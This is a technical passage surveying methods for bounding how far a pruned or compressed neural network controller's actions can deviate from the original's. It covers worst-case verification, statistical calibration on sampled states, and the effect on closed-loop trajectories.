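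Pruning the weight 0.1 from the two-input controller changes the first unit's weighted sum by −0.1s₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and leaves the second unit's unchanged. The ReLUs cannot enlarge either difference and both output weights are 1, so the action changes by at most 0.1, which is the true maximum.

The Lipschitz product is a coarser version of the same recursion. Replacing every vector with a limit on its length and every matrix with its spectral norm gives

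D_ℓ = ‖δW_ℓ‖ r_{ℓ−1} + ‖Ŵ_ℓ‖ D_{ℓ−1},

which is the certificate that uses original norms before the pruned layer and pruned norms after it. It keeps one number per layer, whereas interval tracking keeps an interval for every unit.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses another closed form, which measures a vector by its largest entry and a matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values. It bounds the signal entering each layer using a range analysis of the original network, so this bound need not be a product of norms. The table compares all three methods on the two-input controller and on the earlier network, which has 17 inputs, 256 hidden units, output weights of 1 and biases that keep every unit on. Each pruned weight changes by 0.1.

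| Pruned weights | True maximum | Lipschitz product | Largest-entry formula | Interval tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, two-input controller | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One, 17-input network | 0.1 | 6.6 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| All 256 from one input | 25.6 | 105.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| All 4,352 in the first layer | 435.2 | 435.2 | 435.2 | 435.2 |

Interval tracking is exact in every row, but only because the output layer directly follows the pruned one. In a 256-unit layer with the random weights used earlier, the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to about 18. If every incoming error is at most 0.01, interval tracking allows an error of 0.18 in each unit of the next layer, as if all 256 errors could reach their limits at once with the worst combination of signs. The spectral norm limits the growth of the whole error vector's length to a factor of 2.83. With several dense layers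 after the pruned one, plain interval tracking is therefore looser than the Lipschitz product. Both bounds are sound, so an engineer can compute both at each layer and keep the smaller.

Interval bounds also don't account for errors that cancel. In the earlier network with two weights of 1 and an input between 0 and 1, compression changes the weights to 0.5 and 2 and leaves the output the same. The first layer's error lies between −0.5 and 0. In the second layer, the recursion doubles that error and adds an interval from 0 to 1, which gives a range from −1 to 1. If the computation instead stores the first layer's error as −0.5x, where x is the state, the second layer's error is x + 2(−0.5x) = 0, which is exact.

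Storing errors as linear functions of the state works perfectly as long as no unit can switch on or off. When a unit can switch, the computation has to enclose e between two straight lines. If d lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ e ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, these lines allow any e between −0.05 and 0.05 at d = 0, where the true e is zero. This slack accumulates from layer to layer. A smaller region of states reduces it, as with local Lipschitz constants.

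### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Computer scientists call this approach differential verification. The *ReluDiff* tool pairs the units of the two networks and propagates intervals for their differences. If the final interval is too wide, the tool splits the input region and repeats the analysis on each part. It compares the two networks' gradients to choose the input whose split is most likely to tighten the result.

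In *NeuroDiff*, Paulsen (2020) found the earlier approximations too loose and replaced them with finer convex ones, similar to the two lines above. The new tool was more accurate and faster by many orders of magnitude. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) also describes DiffRNN, an extension to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next.

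VeryDiff (Teuber et al., 2025) represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a coefficient vary together, so the zonotope retains the relation between them. VeryDiff propagates one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example with two copies of a small network. The third zonotope gives a difference of exactly zero. Subtracting the copies' separate zonotopes gives an interval from −1 to 1, because each copy accumulates its own approximation errors.

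These tools were built around ReLU, but many controllers use tanh. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to pairs where one network uses an activation with a bounded slope and the other uses a polynomial approximation of it. Slope bounds are also enough to handle a tanh controller. If a unit's slope stays between 0.07 and 1 over the relevant range, e lies between 0.07d and d. Other work, such as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), develops the splitting strategy further.

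There is less evidence on pruned networks than on quantised ones, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. *ReluDiff* reports its comparisons on quantised networks. *MUC-G4* (2025) gives a reason to expect pruning to be harder. It verifies a compressed network by reusing parts of a proof about the original. This worked well after quantisation, which left most units in the same on/off state. Pruning disturbed these states more, and the search needed more computation. The same disturbance would loosen a bound on the difference between the two networks, because the bound's slack comes from units that can switch.

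### When pruning removes whole units

If pruning only sets individual weights to zero, every unit still has a counterpart in the other network. Structured pruning deletes entire units, which leaves tools such as ReluDiff and NeuroDiff with nothing to compare them with. *SimCert* gives each deleted unit a dummy counterpart whose output is always zero, so the error at that unit is the negative of the original unit's output.

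Li, Song and Li also simplify the recursion by assuming that the remaining weights keep their values, so the missing units are the only source of error. That assumption fails for second-order pruning, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. An engineer can still use dummy units, but has to include these adjustments in δW.

The linear bounds can also show over how much of a region the error stays within a tolerance. In one of *SimCert*'s examples, the tolerance is 0.5, a state x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the error lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of x, proves that the error is within tolerance with probability at least 0.139. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, raises this to 0.236. Both are far below the 0.778 that the linear bounds guarantee directly, since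 the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.556. The inequalities are more useful with many inputs, where the exact calculation is harder. All three probabilities depend on the assumed distribution of states.

Geometry can be used to compare networks without pairing their units. Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2026) compress ReLU networks with TropNNC, which finds redundant units and chooses new weights for those it keeps. The method relies on tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that uses polytopes (shapes with flat sides) to represent functions built from sums and maxima.

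The two-input controller shows how such shapes can bound an error. Its action is the largest of four linear functions of the state, one for each on/off pattern. Plotting their coefficients gives a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (0, 1) and (1, 1.1). Deleting the weight 0.1 turns it into a unit square. No point of either shape is more than 0.1 from the other. The action can change by at most this distance times the length of the state, which is at most √2. The bound is therefore 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141, between the true maximum of 0.1 and the Lipschitz product of 0.2.

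### Semidefinite programs for the pair

*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2020) analyses all layers of both networks at once. It describes every unit by quadratic inequalities and uses a semidefinite program to find the smallest error bound they imply, much as LipSDP does for the Lipschitz constant.

A ReLU with weighted sum v and output z satisfies

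z ≥ 0,  z − v ≥ 0,  z(z − v) = 0.

Together, these conditions define max(0, v) exactly. To connect the two networks, Li, Drummond and Duncan multiply a non-negative quantity from one by a non-negative quantity from the other:

z(ẑ − v̂) ≥ 0,  ẑ(z − v) ≥ 0.

Adding the last two inequalities and using the equality for each network gives e(d − e) ≥ 0, where d = v̂ − v and e = ẑ − z.

This is enough to recover the exact answer for the two-input controller. Its first unit has d = −0.1s₂, and

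e² = d² − (d − e)² − 2e(d − e) ≤ d² = 0.01s₂² ≤ 0.01.

The error is therefore at most 0.1. The second unit has the same weighted sum in both networks and contributes nothing. In a larger network, the solver has to find the right combination of inequalities. The result for a pruned network has the form

‖π(s) − π̂(s)‖² ≤ γ + γ_s‖s‖²

for every state in a given box, so the bound can be smaller near the centre.

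In practice, the bounds were much looser. Li, Drummond and Duncan generated 100 random networks of each depth, with one input and one output, and rounded the weights, biases and inputs to multiples of a quarter. They report the logarithm of a squared ratio. The table shows this converted to the ratio of the bound to the actual error. "Closest" refers to the input where the error came nearest to the bound.

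| Hidden layers | Bound / error, closest | Bound / error, typical | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 0.9 s |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 3.8 | 10 | 20 s |
| 4 | 7.0 | 20 | 88 s |

This bound also loosened with depth, by a factor of about 1.7 per extra layer on average. Similarity between the networks tightened it surprisingly little. For pairs of unrelated random networks with four hidden layers, the typical ratio was 36, less than twice the ratio for similar pairs.

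For pruning, Li, Drummond and Duncan plot only one case, a random network of 20 units in which they set the weights of the eight weakest to zero. The bound lies above the error everywhere, but they don't quantify the gap.

The larger obstacle is that running time grows with the sixth power of the number of units, and memory with the fourth. A controller with two hidden layers of 256 units has 12.8 times as many units as a network with four layers of ten. If the 88 seconds grew at that rate, the computation for the controller would take about 12 years.

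### Choosing the smaller network by its worst case

In *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2024) fix the size of the smaller network and use a semidefinite program to choose weights that minimize the bound on the worst-case error. The usual approach is to prune the network first and then bound the error.

The problem is no longer convex because the unknown weights multiply the unknown multipliers of the inequalities. Drummond and colleagues make it convex again by tying some of the multipliers together and treating each remaining product as a single new variable. After solving for the products, they divide by the multipliers to recover the weights. This approach excludes many possible solutions and loosens the bound.

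Their first example replaces a network that has one input and ten hidden units with networks that have one to nine hidden units. The bound fell steadily as the number of hidden units increased, but the actual worst-case error was higher with two units than with one. A smaller bound therefore does not prove that one network imitates the original better than another.

The second example starts from a network with four hidden layers of four units. Deleting the 32 smallest of its 56 weights made the network output 0.5 for every input, while a synthesised network with three layers of three units kept some of the variation in the original's output. The comparison gives synthesis an advantage because the pruned network was not retrained. Both examples are tiny, and Drummond and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to scale.

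### Joining the two networks into one

Another approach reduces the comparison to a problem about a single network, which existing tools can solve. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, define the maximum action deviation, which they call the model reduction precision ρ, as the largest distance between the outputs of a network and its smaller version over a set of inputs.

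To compute it, they combine the two networks into one large network. The first layer sends the same input to both halves, the middle layers keep the halves separate, and an added final layer subtracts one output from the other. If the smaller network has fewer layers, they add layers that copy their input until the depths match. The two networks don't need to share any units.

The joined network outputs the exact difference, but the tightness of the bound depends on the tool that analyses it. A tool that represents sets exactly as polyhedra preserves the constraint that both halves receive the same state. A tool that propagates a single box of intervals loses that constraint, and for two copies of the two-input controller it would again return −2.1 to 2.1. Splitting the inputs into small boxes reduces this looseness but requires many more runs.

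Xiang and Shao applied the method to a cruise controller, replacing a network with five layers of 20 units by one with two layers of five. They obtained ρ = 1.0234, which is large for this application because the lead car's braking command is only 2 in the same units. They wanted to verify the original controller faster. With ρ computed beforehand, using the smaller network cut the verification time for a three-second manoeuvre from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds.

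They wrongly state that enlarging the smaller network's output set by ρ/2 in every direction gives a set that contains all outputs of the original network. The correct radius is ρ. For example, if the original network always outputs 0 and the smaller one always outputs 1, then ρ is 1, but enlarging the set {1} by 0.5 gives the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which does not contain 0. The cruise-control calculation uses the smaller radius, so it does not prove that the original controller is safe. *Accelerating Safety Verification of Neural Network Dynamical Systems Using Assured Compressed Models* defines a similar quantity for networks that model the machine itself.

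### From 1,024 units per layer to 128

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*. They trained a ReLU network with five layers of 1,024 units to predict the motion of the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three state variables. They then trained a second network, with five layers of 128 units, to imitate the first. The second network has 66,947 parameters, 98.4% fewer than the first network's 4,205,571. Because they trained the small network from scratch, its units do not correspond to units in the large one.

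Their method divides the set of states into boxes. On each box, an algorithm called CROWN computes linear upper and lower bounds on the large network's outputs. A verifier then uses these bounds to search the box for a state where the two networks' outputs might differ by more than a tolerance ε. If there is none, the method certifies the box. If the verifier finds a candidate, the method runs both networks at that state. If the outputs do differ by more than ε, the state is a counterexample. Otherwise the bounds were too loose, so the method splits the box and repeats the process. Because the method always compares the networks at the same state, it avoids the problem with bounding their output ranges separately, and it doesn't need to match units in one network to units in the other.

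Mathiesen and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.6 for each output. The states covered a cube with sides of 60, so the tolerance was 1% of the cube's width. The run took 89 hours and 13 minutes on an eight-core desktop computer and processed 3,504,327 boxes, each of which was certified or split further. The researchers give the certified share of the region for their other experiments but not for this one.

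The time per box was only about 0.09 seconds, even with more than four million parameters. The number of inputs is what limits the method. If every split produced two boxes, about 1.75 million remained at the end, about as many as in a uniform grid with 120 intervals along each of the three axes. A fourth input that needed equally fine division would extend the run from 89 hours to more than a year. Some inputs would add less time because the method splits only where it must, but Mathiesen and colleagues also name exponential growth with the number of inputs as its main limitation.

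Neither they, nor Xiang and Shao, nor Li, Drummond and Duncan report a Lipschitz-product bound for the same networks, so their results do not show how much tighter a direct comparison is on a realistic controller. Even for a robot with 17 inputs and layers of 256 units, an engineer can track intervals or linear bounds over the whole set of states at once. This is most likely to give a tighter bound than the Lipschitz product when few layers follow the pruned one.

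## Can calibration on data tighten the bound without giving up the guarantee?

The bounds so far use only the weights and a specified set of states. Engineers usually also have thousands of recorded states, and running the original and pruned networks on them takes seconds. This data can give a much smaller bound, but the guarantee then usually covers most states rather than all. It covers every state only if the samples are close enough together for a Lipschitz constant to limit the error between them, which is practical for two or three inputs but infeasible for 17.

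### Rescaling by measured deviations

Shrinking the certificate by a factor measured on recorded states gives up the guarantee, because the system can reach states outside the log. Suppose the cart's log contains no angular velocity above 1 rad/s. The largest measured deviation is then 0.05, about a quarter of the certificate of 0.204. Multiplying the certificate by this ratio gives 0.05, which is below the tolerance of 0.1. But a hard push can spin the pole at 4 rad/s, where the deviation is 0.2.

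The certificate cancels out of this calculation. Multiplying 0.204 by 0.05/0.204 returns 0.05, the largest measured deviation, and a certificate of one million would give the same result. The rescaled number is an estimate of the maximum from below, like F, the result of a search for bad states.

Rescaling a bound that depends on the state, such as Shamrai's C_k(s), works somewhat better. For the cart, this bound is 0.05‖s‖. Whenever the pole swings through the vertical, θ is zero and the deviation equals the bound, so the measured ratio is 1 and the engineer can see that no reduction is justified. In a deeper network, the engineer may not be able to tell this from the log, because a ReLU that is off in every recorded state can switch on in a new one and pass on an error that the measured ratio doesn't include.

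### What a sample can guarantee

Suppose the deviation exceeds some threshold in a share p of the states the machine will meet. The probability that n independently drawn states all miss that share is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the n states exceeds the threshold, then with confidence 1 − δ the share is at most

1 − δ^(1/n).

With 3,000 states, δ = 5% and no exceedances, the limit is 0.1%. One exceedance raises it to 0.16%, and ten raise it to about 0.56%.

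The zero-exceedance formula holds whether the threshold is a tolerance set in advance or the largest deviation in the sample. The rescaled value of 0.05 is therefore a valid limit for 99.9% of states, provided that the log consists of 3,000 independent draws from the states the cart will meet. Likewise, the largest sampled value of Δ(s)/C_k(s) is a valid limit on that ratio for 99.9% of states.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so sampling remains feasible where the methods of the previous two sections are too slow. Sampling also measures the program as it runs on the machine, including any rounding, whereas the certificate needs separate terms to cover rounding.

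How much 0.1% matters depends on the machine. At that rate, a controller that issues 50 commands per second would exceed the threshold once every 20 seconds on average. Showing that it does so at most once an hour would take about 540,000 independent states without an exceedance. The sample also does not bound the deviation in the remaining 0.1% of states. The certificate does, so both results are worth reporting. For the cart, the deviation is at most 0.05 in 99.9% of states and at most 0.204 in all of them.

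*Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* describes the worst-case error over a ball of inputs as a rather restrictive measure, because people usually judge networks by their average loss. Average loss is reasonable for an image classifier, where one error does not affect the next image. It is too weak for a controller, because the mean deviation can be small even when a few deviations are very large. The share of states where the deviation exceeds a tolerance is a compromise between the worst case and the average.

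### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses the deviations at n calibration states to set a threshold. The deviation at a new state is at or below this threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n deviations, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 999 states and α = 0.1%, k is 999, so the threshold is the largest deviation in the sample.

This takes a third of the 3,000 states needed above because the guarantee is weaker. The probability averages over the random choice of both the calibration sample and the new state. About 37% of samples of 999 states give a threshold that more than 0.1% of states exceed, and an engineer can't tell whether their sample is one of these.

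Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration states and the new state are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The pruned network must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) stresses that under these conditions the guarantee holds for any pruning method, even random deletion.

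Second-order pruning makes it easy to break the second condition because it also uses calibration data. In the first section's example, a layer's two inputs were equal on those data, and Optimal Brain Surgeon pruned the layer without changing its output on them. Reusing the same data to set the threshold would give zero, although the deviation is large wherever the two inputs differ.

A valid threshold is useless for a controller if it exceeds the tolerance η. A similar problem occurs in classification. Shihab and colleagues pruned half the weights of a language model that sorts texts into 14 categories, then used conformal prediction to output a set of categories that contains the right one 90% of the time. The sets met the 90% target under four pruning methods, but they contained between 8.6 and 11.2 of the 14 categories on average.

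Any later change to the network also requires a new calibration. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that rounding a model's weights can invalidate a calibration done at full precision. In its experiments, the error rate stayed below the 10% target at every precision because each calibration used the rounded model. A controller that will run in eight-bit integers therefore needs to be calibrated in that format.

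### Choosing how much to prune

Engineers usually prune a network in steps, test it after each step, and stop when the results get worse. Each test is another chance for a bad network to pass by luck. If 20 networks are all slightly worse than the target and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests restores the guarantee, but then 3,000 states without an exceedance only limit the share of exceedances to 0.2%.

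*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a general framework for such choices. One of its procedures, fixed-sequence testing, sets the order of the tests in advance so that the engineer doesn't have to divide the 5% among them. The engineer starts with the lightest pruning, tests each level at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad network only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

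In *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, Alvarez (2024) applied this to a digit classifier with 118,282 parameters. The aim was to limit the share of images on which the pruned and original networks disagree, which can be measured without correct labels. For each pruning level, Alvarez computed the probability of seeing so few disagreements among the 9,000 calibration images if the true share were 2%. A level passed if this probability was at most 10%. With this test, 71% of the weights could be removed, compared with 73% when pruning stopped once the measured share reached 2%.

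The guarantee therefore reduced sparsity by two percentage points. The method applies directly to a controller if "disagreement" means a deviation above η. However, it may allow little pruning. On a network that marks growths in colonoscopy images, Alvarez could remove only 2% of the weights while keeping the average mismatch between the marked areas below 2%.

*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a different kind of compression. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and deleting some of them saves memory. Kang and colleagues count a request as damaged if deletion lowers its quality score by more than 0.10, and they allow at most 5% of requests to be damaged. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, they accept at most 47 damaged requests (3.9%) in a test of 1,200. On one benchmark, requiring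 only that the measured share stay within 5% would have let them delete 5 to 10 percentage points more of the stored results.

On a harder benchmark, even the lightest compression of the same language model failed the test, so the procedure kept the full model. A controller needs the same fallback, so its hardware must be able to run the original network or a less heavily pruned one. Kang and colleagues also point out that choosing the best of several compression methods after seeing their test results requires fresh data or a stricter test. Their 5% applies to an even mixture of tasks, so the share can be higher within one task. For a drone, the share during landing could be far above the average for the whole flight.

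### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples

The certificate's Lipschitz constant can also be estimated from data. Weng, Zhang and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), with a method called CLEVER. It computes the network's slope at random points around an image and keeps the largest slope from each batch of 1,024 points. Extreme-value theory allows only a few forms for the distribution of such maxima, and one of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits this distribution to 500 batch maxima and takes the fitted upper end as the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score, which is the classifier's margin between two classes divided by this constant, estimates how far the image can change before its classification does.

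The fitted value can lie above every sampled slope, so it is a better estimate than the largest sampled slope. But it can still be too low, which makes the score too high. The score exceeded the size of a successful attack on up to 25% of test images for one large classifier, Inception-v3, and on at most 4% for two others.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), which introduced LipMIP, compares the estimates with exact values on small networks:

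| Method | Error, digit classifier | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled slope | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% |
| Product of norms | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER has the smallest errors in the table, but a certificate needs an estimate that is never too low. An engineer who used CLEVER's estimate for the digit classifier in a pruning certificate would have to multiply the result by about 1.6 to correct it, and couldn't know that factor without the exact value.

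Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The counterexample puts a staircase function, which rounds each input up to the nearest step, in front of an ordinary network. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant even though its output changes at every step. Replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp makes the function Lipschitz continuous, as CLEVER requires, but any fixed number of samples can still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough.

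Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the method is for people who can see inside the network. These users can ignore the staircase and compute slopes from the network behind it. In a test of this approach with a 121-layer classifier, rounding the images to three bits per colour no longer inflated the scores, which fell by 22 to 28%. This solves the problem for staircases the user knows about, but the estimate is still not a bound.

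Both points matter for controllers, where eight-bit sensors and rounded signals create real staircase functions. Steep regions can also be small without any rounding. CLEVER's 512,000 samples have a 60% chance of missing a region that fills a millionth of the volume. In a box of states, a region is that small if it is a tenth as wide as the box in six of the inputs and spans the box in the rest.

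*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) adds a safety margin to the same kind of estimate by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the fitted Lipschitz constant. The paper applies this to the error between a learned model of a machine and the machine itself. That upper end exceeds the true constant with a probability the user chooses, but only if the fitted distribution describes the slopes well, an assumption the binomial test does not need.

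### Samples plus a proven Lipschitz constant

With a proven Lipschitz constant, sampling can give a guarantee for every state. Suppose every state in the set lies within a distance r of some sampled state s_i, and K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference π̂ − π. Moving from s_i to s changes the difference by at most Kr, so

maximum deviation ≤ largest sampled deviation + K r.

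The distance r is the covering radius. The sum of the two networks' Lipschitz constants is always a valid K.

For the two-input controller with the weight 0.1 deleted, the constants are 1.49 and 1.41, so K = 2.90. Dividing the square of states into cells with sides of 0.1 and sampling the centre of each takes 400 points.

| Cell width | Points | Largest sampled deviation | K r | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
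| 0.1 | 400 | 0.095 | 0.205 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.0995 | 0.0205 | 0.120 |

With 400 points, the bound is looser than the Lipschitz product, which gave 0.2. With 40,000 points, it is within 20% of the true maximum of 0.1. A loose K matters little here because it multiplies a distance that the engineer can shrink by adding samples.

The number of inputs, d, limits when this approach is practical. Covering a box from −1 to 1 in each input with cells 0.1 wide takes 20^d points, which is 400 for two inputs and about 10²² for 17. At a billion evaluations per second, the 17-input case would take more than 400,000 years. If the constant K is three times too large, the same bound takes 3^d times as many points, a factor of 9 for two inputs and 129 million for 17.

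Uneven sampling reduces the number of samples needed. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) gives each sample its own radius r_i, adds the constant times r_i to the error at that sample, and takes the largest sum over all samples. With a tolerance η, a sample with deviation Δ(s_i) therefore covers a ball of radius (η − Δ(s_i))/K, so regions where the networks nearly agree need few points. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) uses a related idea to enclose the maximum of a function. It bounds the function on each box, discards boxes that cannot contain the maximum, and halves the others along every input, so it too is practical only for a few inputs.

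*ReachNN* (2019) had already applied the principle to controllers. It replaces a neural controller with a simpler function to predict the machine's motion, and uses the controller's Lipschitz constant to bound the resulting error, analytically or from samples.

### Planning the data around the bound

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues use the covering argument in reverse in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*. They start from the error ε that a control system can tolerate and work out how dense the training data must be. If the network's error is at most ε_D at every training point, the covering radius can be at most

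r = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN),

where L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network. The "sparsification" in their title refers to thinning out the training data, and their method leaves the number of weights unchanged.

To allow a larger radius, they train the network to match both the command and the slope of the original controller at each point, and they penalise large weights. They tested this on a pendulum with two states and one motor, using 350 grid points and a network with two hidden layers of ten units. The network's Lipschitz constant fell from 384 to 208, and the largest error on the training points fell from 3.2 to 1.8. If L_MPC is small, the lower constant alone reduces the number of points needed by a factor of up to 3.4.

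The remaining gap is large. A square grid of 350 points over the range of states that Alsmeier and colleagues use has a covering radius of about 0.19, so the network's Lipschitz constant alone adds 39 to the bound, over 20 times the largest error on the grid. Reducing that term to 1 would take more than half a million points. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative but consider it useful for planning data and training.

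They have to assume that the MPC controller has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is not guaranteed for nonlinear MPC. Pruning avoids this problem, because an engineer can compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of both the original and the pruned network. Each new sample also takes less computation, because it requires running both networks once instead of solving an optimisation problem.

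### The pruned controller visits different states

The guarantees that hold for most states assume that the sample represents the states the machine will reach. Those states depend partly on the controller, so a log recorded with the original controller may not represent the states the machine reaches with the pruned one.

In the cart example, the deleted weight is the controller's response to angular velocity, which damps the swing of the pole. Without it the pole can swing faster, and the deviation grows in proportion to the pole's speed. The log may correctly show that the pole exceeds 1 rad/s at most 0.1% of the time under the original controller, but the pole may exceed that speed more often under the pruned one. An ellipsoid fitted to logged states, as in the data-weighted bound, has the same problem.

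The most direct remedy is to run the pruned controller and record what the original would have done at each state it visits. This removes the mismatch if starting states and disturbances have the same distribution in the test runs as in real operation. In a simulator, the result also depends on how well the simulator matches the machine. Each pruning level and each later correction to the weights needs its own runs.

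However, states from the same run are not independent. At 50 commands per second, one minute of operation produces 3,000 states, but each is nearly the same as the one before, so the 0.1% limit does not apply. Each run has to count as one sample, scored by its largest deviation. If 300 independent runs stay below the threshold throughout, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of future runs will exceed it at any point. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs, or 25 hours of operation if each run lasts 30 seconds. The limit holds only for runs of the tested length, so 30-second tests do not cover an hour of flight.

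If fresh runs are too dangerous or expensive, an engineer can keep the old log and allow for the shift in which states the machine visits. Suppose the pruned controller visits no region of states more than five times as often as the original does. A region that accounts for 0.1% of visits under the original then accounts for at most 0.5% under the pruned controller. The factor of five must come from knowledge of the machine, because the log contains no runs of the pruned controller. If pruning takes the machine to states that the original never visits, no finite factor exists.

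An allowance in distance can still work in that case. Suppose the pruned controller, from the same start and with the same disturbances, keeps the machine within a distance ρ of where the original would have taken it. The deviation then exceeds the recorded one by at most Kρ. For the cart, the difference between the controllers is 0.05ω, so K is 0.05. A ρ of 0.5 then raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.075, which is still within the tolerance of 0.1. But ρ depends on the deviations, so finding it requires analyzing how errors propagate through time.

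The covering argument and the certificate hold no matter how often the machine visits each state, as long as it stays inside the stated set. The pruned controller also has to keep it there.

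## What does a bound on the action say about stability, safety and reward?

A certificate limits how far pruning can shift a single command. The shifted command leaves the machine in a slightly different state, which affects the pruned controller's next command. These differences can shrink or grow over time, depending on the machine and the original controller. The same certificate can therefore guarantee that the original and pruned trajectories stay within 0.05 of each other on one machine, but guarantee almost nothing on another.

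### How far the trajectory can move

Suppose action a moves the machine from state s to f(s, a), and changing the action by one unit changes the next state by at most L_u. Suppose also that the original closed loop contracts, meaning that one step under the original controller multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ < 1.

Start both controllers from the same state, and let s_t and ŝ_t be the states they reach after t steps. To compare the next states, we insert the action that the original controller would have taken at ŝ_t:

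‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖f(ŝ_t, π̂(ŝ_t)) − f(ŝ_t, π(ŝ_t))‖ + ‖f(ŝ_t, π(ŝ_t)) − f(s_t, π(s_t))‖.

If the action deviation is at most ε, the first term is at most L_u ε. The second is at most ρ times the current gap. The gap after t steps is therefore at most

L_u ε (1 + ρ + … + ρ^{t−1}) < L_u ε / (1 − ρ).

For example, suppose a system's state is a single number that follows s_{t+1} = 1.05 s_t + 0.1 a_t. Without control, the state moves 5% further from zero at each step. The controller a = −1.5s changes this to s_{t+1} = 0.9 s_t, so ρ = 0.9 and L_u = 0.1. If pruning changes each action by at most 0.05, the gap between the original and pruned systems' states stays below 0.1 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 at every step. No smaller limit would be valid, because a pruned controller whose action is always 0.05 too high makes the state settle at 0.05 instead of 0.

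The result depends heavily on how the engineer obtains ρ. A common shortcut uses only norms. The machine multiplies a difference in state by 1.05, and the controller's response can add at most 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, which gives a growth factor of 1.2. The controller actually subtracts 0.15, but using norms loses the sign. With a growth factor of 1.2, the same sum gives a bound of about 227 on the gap after 50 steps. The machine and the certificate have not changed, so the whole increase comes from the estimate of the closed loop.

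The way the engineer measures distance also matters, because two trajectories of a stable machine can move apart in a single step when distance is measured as ordinary length. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn analyse a power converter whose state is a current and a voltage. Under a fixed input, the gap between two of its trajectories shrinks by about 2% per step in the long run, but the matrix that advances this gap has a spectral norm of 2.17, so a single step can more than double it. Multiplying the current by 13.2 before computing lengths lowers the norm to 0.98, and the recursion then gives a finite limit.

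The certificate and the contraction usually hold only in some region of states, so the pruned controller has to keep the machine there. The recursion proves that it does if the original controller keeps the machine at least L_u ε/(1 − ρ) from the region's edge. While the machine with the pruned controller is inside the region, the inequality applies to its next step, and the resulting gap between the two runs is too small for that step to take it outside. In the example, if the assumptions hold for |s| ≤ 1, any start with |s| ≤ 0.95 is safe. Both runs must also have the same disturbances, since the recursion compares runs that differ only in the controller.

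A bounded gap does not guarantee that the pruned controller reaches the target, because that requires the action deviation to be zero at the target. If the deviation also grows by at most K per unit of distance from the target, each step of the pruned loop multiplies that distance by at most ρ + L_u K. For a network without biases and a target at s = 0, the Lipschitz-product certificate is proportional to the length of the state, so a certificate of B over |s| ≤ R gives K = B/R. A certificate of 0.05 over |s| ≤ 1 then gives a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905, which is below 1, so the pruned machine converges to zero.

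### Why two close networks can behave very differently

Even if two networks' outputs always agree to within ε, their closed-loop states can drift arbitrarily far apart. Suppose one controller for the drifting machine above always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 0.05. The states differ by about 1 after 50 steps and by more than 1,700 after 200. Neither controller corrects the drift, so the gap keeps growing.

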